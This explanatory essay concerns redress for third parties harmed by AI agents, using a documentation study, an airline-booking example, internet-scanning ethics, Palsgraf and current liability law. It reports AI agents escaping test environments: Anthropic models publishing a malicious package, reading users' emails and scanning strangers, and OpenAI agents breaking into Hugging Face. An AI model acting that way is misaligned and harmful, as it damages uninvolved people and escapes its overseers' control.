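Even careful review lets some harmful actions through, and some of these affect people who never used the system. These people can't change its settings or read its logs, and they usually have no contract with its operator. They need a way to find out who acted and, where possible, to refuse the action beforehand. Afterwards, the operator should tell them what happened, let them challenge it, and repair the damage or pay for it. The operator may owe them all this even if the risk was acceptable at the time.

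### What public documents tell outsiders

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Hanjing Shi and Dominic DiFranzo of Lehigh University examined 63 public documents about AI agents. Forty-six were research papers, and most of the others were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded how clearly each document showed certain features, including *contestability*, an affected person's ability to challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy.

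| Feature | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

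The rows for checkpoints and recovery each leave out one document to which the feature did not apply.

Nearly half of the documents clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but only one clearly explained how an affected person could challenge an action, and that document was about AI design in general. The standard was fairly strict, since retrying a failed task did not count as recovery and a feedback form without a documented review counted as partial at best.

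One person did most of the coding, and Shi and DiFranzo report no independent check of it. Distinguishing "clear" from "partial" takes judgement, but the main contrast would probably remain if someone else did the coding. If another coder upgraded a quarter of the partial cases of recovery to "clear", the count would rise from 2 to about 12, still far below the 40 for tool use.

Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents because they described agents in detail, so the counts do not show how common these features are. Researchers have little reason to describe a complaints procedure in a paper, and companies may have procedures that they do not publish, though an unpublished procedure is of little use to a stranger.

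### Following one cancelled booking

Shi and DiFranzo propose following a single action through seven stages, and they use airline bookings as one example. Suppose two colleagues share a booking to Lisbon. One can no longer go and asks the airline's AI agent to "cancel my trip". The agent cancels both seats, and the other colleague, who has never used the agent, finds out at the airport.

1. *Permission.* The customer could give up her own seat. The agent had to establish whether she could also give up his, since access to a booking is not authority over everyone on it.
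2. *Action.* The airline needs to identify the step that changed something for somebody else. Here it was the command that cancelled the booking, and it affected two people.
3. *Trace.* A record should connect the customer's request, the airline's policy and the cancellation. Engineers may need all of it, but the other passenger needs only the part about his seat and the authority the airline relied on.
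4. *Checkpoint.* Before cancelling, the agent should have shown the customer both names and asked her to confirm. "Shall I proceed?" would not have revealed the mistake.
5. *Validation.* A separate program could have compared the request with the passenger list in the airline's own records. It would also have needed the power to stop the cancellation.
6. *Recovery.* If the seat is still free, the airline can restore it. If not, it has to compensate him. If his seat cost $180 and the next flight costs $420, a refund alone leaves him $240 out of pocket, and late.
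7. *Contestation.* He needs a reference number for the cancellation, a person who can review it, and an answer within a reasonable time. He must be able to get these without his colleague's login.

The airline could do well at the third stage and still fail him at the last. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed records can become a substitute for accountability, because an operator can document an action fully without giving anyone the power to question it.

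Keeping more records is also only a partial answer, because logs can contain private messages and details about employees. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each audience a limited view of the same record and preserving selected evidence once a dispute begins. But the operator has to keep records long enough for people to discover the harm. Anthropic found its January incident in August, which it could not have done if it had deleted its transcripts after 90 days.

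### Identifying the operator of a network scan

The operator of an untargeted action usually has no list of the people affected. Researchers who scan the internet have worked with this problem for more than a decade. In 2013, a team at the University of Michigan released ZMap, a free program that can send a small probe to nearly every public IPv4 address in about 45 minutes. IPv4, the older internet addressing system, has more than three billion public addresses.

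Replies to these scans can benefit the public. In February 2013, the team found at least 3.4 million devices still exposed to security flaws disclosed two weeks earlier. But nobody could ask billions of owners for permission beforehand, and owners had no standard way to signal that they did not want to be scanned.

The team therefore tried to keep the burden small and make itself easy to find. In a typical scan, each address received one 40-byte probe. ZMap contacted addresses in random order, so even at full speed a network of 256 addresses received a probe only about every ten seconds. A website on the scanning machines explained the research and gave an email address where people could ask to be excluded. The machines' public names identified them as research scanners, and the team warned university staff who might receive complaints.

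The ZMap team ran about 200 scans in a year and heard from 145 recipients. Most either warned the team that its machines might be infected or politely asked to be excluded. Fifteen responses were hostile, and in two cases someone retaliated by flooding the team with traffic. The team excluded 91 organisations and individuals, who held about 3.75 million addresses, or 0.11% of all public addresses. Two internet providers held roughly half of those 3.75 million, so they had opted out on behalf of many customers who probably didn't know about the scans.

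Being easy to identify did not prevent every misunderstanding. According to a talk summary in InfoconDB, an archive of security conferences, somebody once mistook the group's scanning for an Iranian attack on American banks, and the FBI visited. A tiny probe can also do damage. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet threats, describes an old fault that made some Cisco routers crash when they received an empty probe.

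In *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024), the project's developers stand by most of their original advice and add that researchers should check whether somebody already has the data they need, and publish their own so that others don't have to repeat the scan. Researchers should also test new probes on their own systems, because a harmless probe can look like a failed login in the recipient's records. The developers allow exceptions, for instance when researchers are tracking an attacker who would recognise them.

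RFC 9511, an internet specification, describes how a probe can carry a link to an explanation of its purpose, or how the scanning machine can publish that explanation in a predictable place. Similarly, each email, form or upload an AI agent sends could include the operator's name, a reference number for the task, and a contact address that a person reads.

### Why few people opt out

The 145 responses do not show that everybody else was content. Network staff who block scans have often come across them by accident during other maintenance, and most people at home never look at their router's logs. The number of refusals an operator receives is roughly

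people who would object × share who know × share who can identify the operator × share who write

Imagine an action that reaches 10,000 people, 2,000 of whom would object. If 5% of those know about it, half of those can identify the operator, and half of those bother to write, the operator receives

2,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 refusals

It would seem that 0.25% of people objected, when the true figure was 20%.

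Many scanners also make refusal difficult. In *Please Stop Knocking on My Door*, Kasama, Endo and colleagues (2025) studied traffic sent to unused internet addresses and identified 46 scanning organisations. Nearly 70% of the scanners that seemed to be conducting surveys did not disclose who ran them. Among those the team could identify, about half had no effective way to opt out. If both figures apply to the same group, a network owner could opt out of only about 15% of the scanners, and would have to write to each one separately.

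Operators also need to check who is asking to opt out, or anyone could remove somebody else's network from useful research. Kasama and colleagues found only seven scanners that confirmed a request came from a legitimate administrator. Requiring too much proof, however, will discourage legitimate administrators from opting out.

It is harder to decide how long a refusal should last. The ZMap developers let exclusions expire after one or two years, because internet addresses change hands, and report that most people do not ask again. Some may have stopped caring, while others may have given up the address or not realised that the exclusion had ended. Microsoft keeps an exclusion from its own scans until somebody asks to reverse it. This respects the person who objected, but the exclusion may also apply to the address's next owner. An operator could find out who still objects by sending a reminder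 before each exclusion expires.

Opting out also protects people only from later actions. That is usually enough for ZMap, since one probe has almost no effect on the recipient and there will be more scans. It doesn't help with a malicious software package or a false police tip, which does its damage the first time. For actions like these, or messages that take up people's time, operators should ask people to opt in, as AI Village eventually did with its request form.

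### Telling people afterwards

People who had no chance to refuse depend on the operator to tell them what happened. The companies that Anthropic contacted in July had not noticed the attacks on them, so they might have left their systems exposed if Anthropic had not told them. Anthropic also gave PyPI's staff technical details that would help them recognise the activity.

A notice to a company may not reach everyone affected. The 433 users whose email addresses Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded, for example, depend on the company that runs the website to tell them. In its July account, Anthropic does not mention contacting the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the malicious package, or of the roughly 9,000 targets that its research model scanned.

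Writing to all 9,000 owners might do more harm than good. If each spent five minutes on the message, that would take 750 hours in total, mostly over a scan that had no effect. A public notice giving the times and the scanner's addresses would let worried owners check their own records. Someone whose personal information the model had read should get an individual message, because they may need to watch for fraud or change a password.

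A useful notice explains what the system did and when, which information or equipment it affected, what the operator has already repaired, and what the recipient should do now. It also names a person to contact. The operator should offer to pay for reasonable work that the incident caused, even if nothing was stolen. If two engineers each spend 20 hours at $100 an hour checking a company's systems, the incident has cost the company $4,000.

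### The unforeseen victim

If the operator refuses to pay, the victim may have to sue. In most negligence cases, the victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. American lawyers still learn the problem of the unexpected victim from *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928), a decision of New York's highest court.

Helen Palsgraf was standing on a railway platform when two men ran to catch a train. Two guards helped the second man aboard, and he dropped his package. It contained fireworks, which exploded. The shock knocked over some scales at the far end of the platform, and they injured her. A jury awarded Palsgraf $6,000, but the court overturned the award by four votes to three.

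Chief Judge Cardozo wrote for the majority that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed". The guards may have been careless towards the man or his package, but nothing about the package suggested a danger to a woman standing some distance away. They had broken no duty to her, so she could not base her claim on a wrong to somebody else.

Judge Andrews, who dissented, thought that everyone owes the world at large a duty not to create unreasonable danger. Anyone injured by a careless act may then have a claim, whether or not the injury was foreseeable. Andrews limited liability at a later step, by asking whether the act was a *proximate cause* of the injury. This depends on how directly the act led to the injury and how far apart they were in time and space. He admitted that the cut-off is a matter of practical judgement.

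One of Anthropic's incidents shows how the two opinions apply to AI agents. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package gave it access to a security firm. The model had no information that the firm existed, and nobody at Anthropic had it in mind. We can assume, for the sake of argument, that leaving the exercise connected to the internet was careless.

On Andrews's view, the firm has a good case. Giving an open internet connection to a model that attacks computers endangers somebody, so Anthropic had a duty of care. The causal link is also fairly direct, because the firm's automatic scanner installed the package within about an hour. Anthropic could reply that the firm was wrong to treat PyPI packages as safe to install, but that might only reduce the compensation it owes.

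On Cardozo's view, the result depends on how a court describes the people at risk. The duty does not require that anyone could have named this firm beforehand. The firm is among those at risk if the court counts everyone whose systems the model could reach through an open connection, but not if it considers only the dangers of an exercise that everybody believed was closed. The first description seems better, because the main reason to check that a test is closed is to protect outsiders.

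The two opinions would often lead to the same result for more remote victims. Suppose a hospital relied on the security firm for warnings and missed one because the firm's staff were busy investigating the package. Cardozo would probably find no duty to the hospital. Andrews would accept the duty but might well find the harm too remote. The difference in reasoning still matters in an American trial, where the judge usually decides whether there was a duty and the jury whether the cause was close enough.

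An operator gains little protection by not listing the people its agent could affect, even though it might worry that a written list would be used as proof that it foresaw the harm. Cardozo's test covers what a reasonable person would have perceived, and published incidents change what a reasonable person would perceive. After the summer of 2026, an AI developer would struggle to argue that nobody could expect a test model to attack a stranger.

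### Gaps in liability for AI agents

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Stanford paper with a similar view, that autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility. Under AB 316, defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, so the law does not settle the dispute in *Palsgraf*.

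Srinivasan (2026) points out that the law assumes a simple chain, in which one company builds a system, another deploys it and a user directs it. If one company's agent persuades another company's agent to send a harmful message, each operator can blame the other, and the victim may be unable to find out which is right. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require records that would let people trace such actions, before courts have to improvise.

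The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defect in the product injures someone, the manufacturer is liable even if it was not careless. A bystander who never bought or used the product can claim, but must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

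The directive leaves out much of the harm that AI agents have caused. Only individuals can claim, which excludes the companies that Anthropic's models attacked. It covers injury, damage to private property and the destruction or corruption of personal files, but not time lost to unwanted messages. A model still in internal testing has probably not reached the market, so the directive would not cover it either. *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* notes that it is also unsettled how courts will apply the rules to particular failures by AI agents.

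Lawyers disagree about how much the law needs to change. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* in the law journal Just Security, finds that essential gaps remain, especially for the developers of AI models. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. But Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven thinks targeted refinements to existing law would be enough, according to *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* in The Regulatory Review.

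Herbosch's view seems right for the cancelled booking, where the passenger knows whom to sue and can prove what he lost. Chesterman (2026), in *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?*, likewise thinks that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control.

The gaps matter more if governments rely on lawsuits to keep AI safe, which is what the White House prefers to new rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Claims disappear for much the same reasons as objections. Suppose that half of the harm comes to the victims' notice, that victims can trace 40% of that to an operator, that they sue over a quarter of what they can trace, and that half of those claims succeed. The operator then pays for

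0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.5%

of the harm. If its agents do $1 million of damage, it pays $25,000, so a precaution that costs $100,000 and prevents all the damage would look like a waste of money.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The largest legal test so far concerns the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked over roughly two and a half days. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI linked it to its agents. Notice therefore went from the victim to the operator.

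OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Both statements could be true if the agents read the data without changing it, but customers would still want to know that somebody had read their files.

State governments began to investigate within weeks. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A coalition of 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

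California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that the company missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. He also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

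No court has ruled on these allegations yet. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident, and would continue to work with Bonta's office. Anthropic's incidents support his first point, but a failure that several companies share can still result from carelessness.

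Bonta is suing OpenAI under California's law against unfair business practices and for *public nuisance*, which covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Because he is not suing for negligence, he does not have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to any particular victim. Public nuisance works well for untargeted actions because the state can act for everyone at risk before anybody knows who the next victim will be. In the complaint, Bonta argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments.

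He wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and remove the danger. He is also seeking restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. There are two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

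The court could count very differently, for example by the number of misleading statements or of people who received them.

If Bonta wins, the penalties would go to the government. Restitution would return money or property that OpenAI had improperly obtained, so it would probably not cover the days Hugging Face's staff spent on repairs. The court's orders could protect future bystanders, but Hugging Face and its customers would probably have to recover their losses through a settlement or a separate claim.
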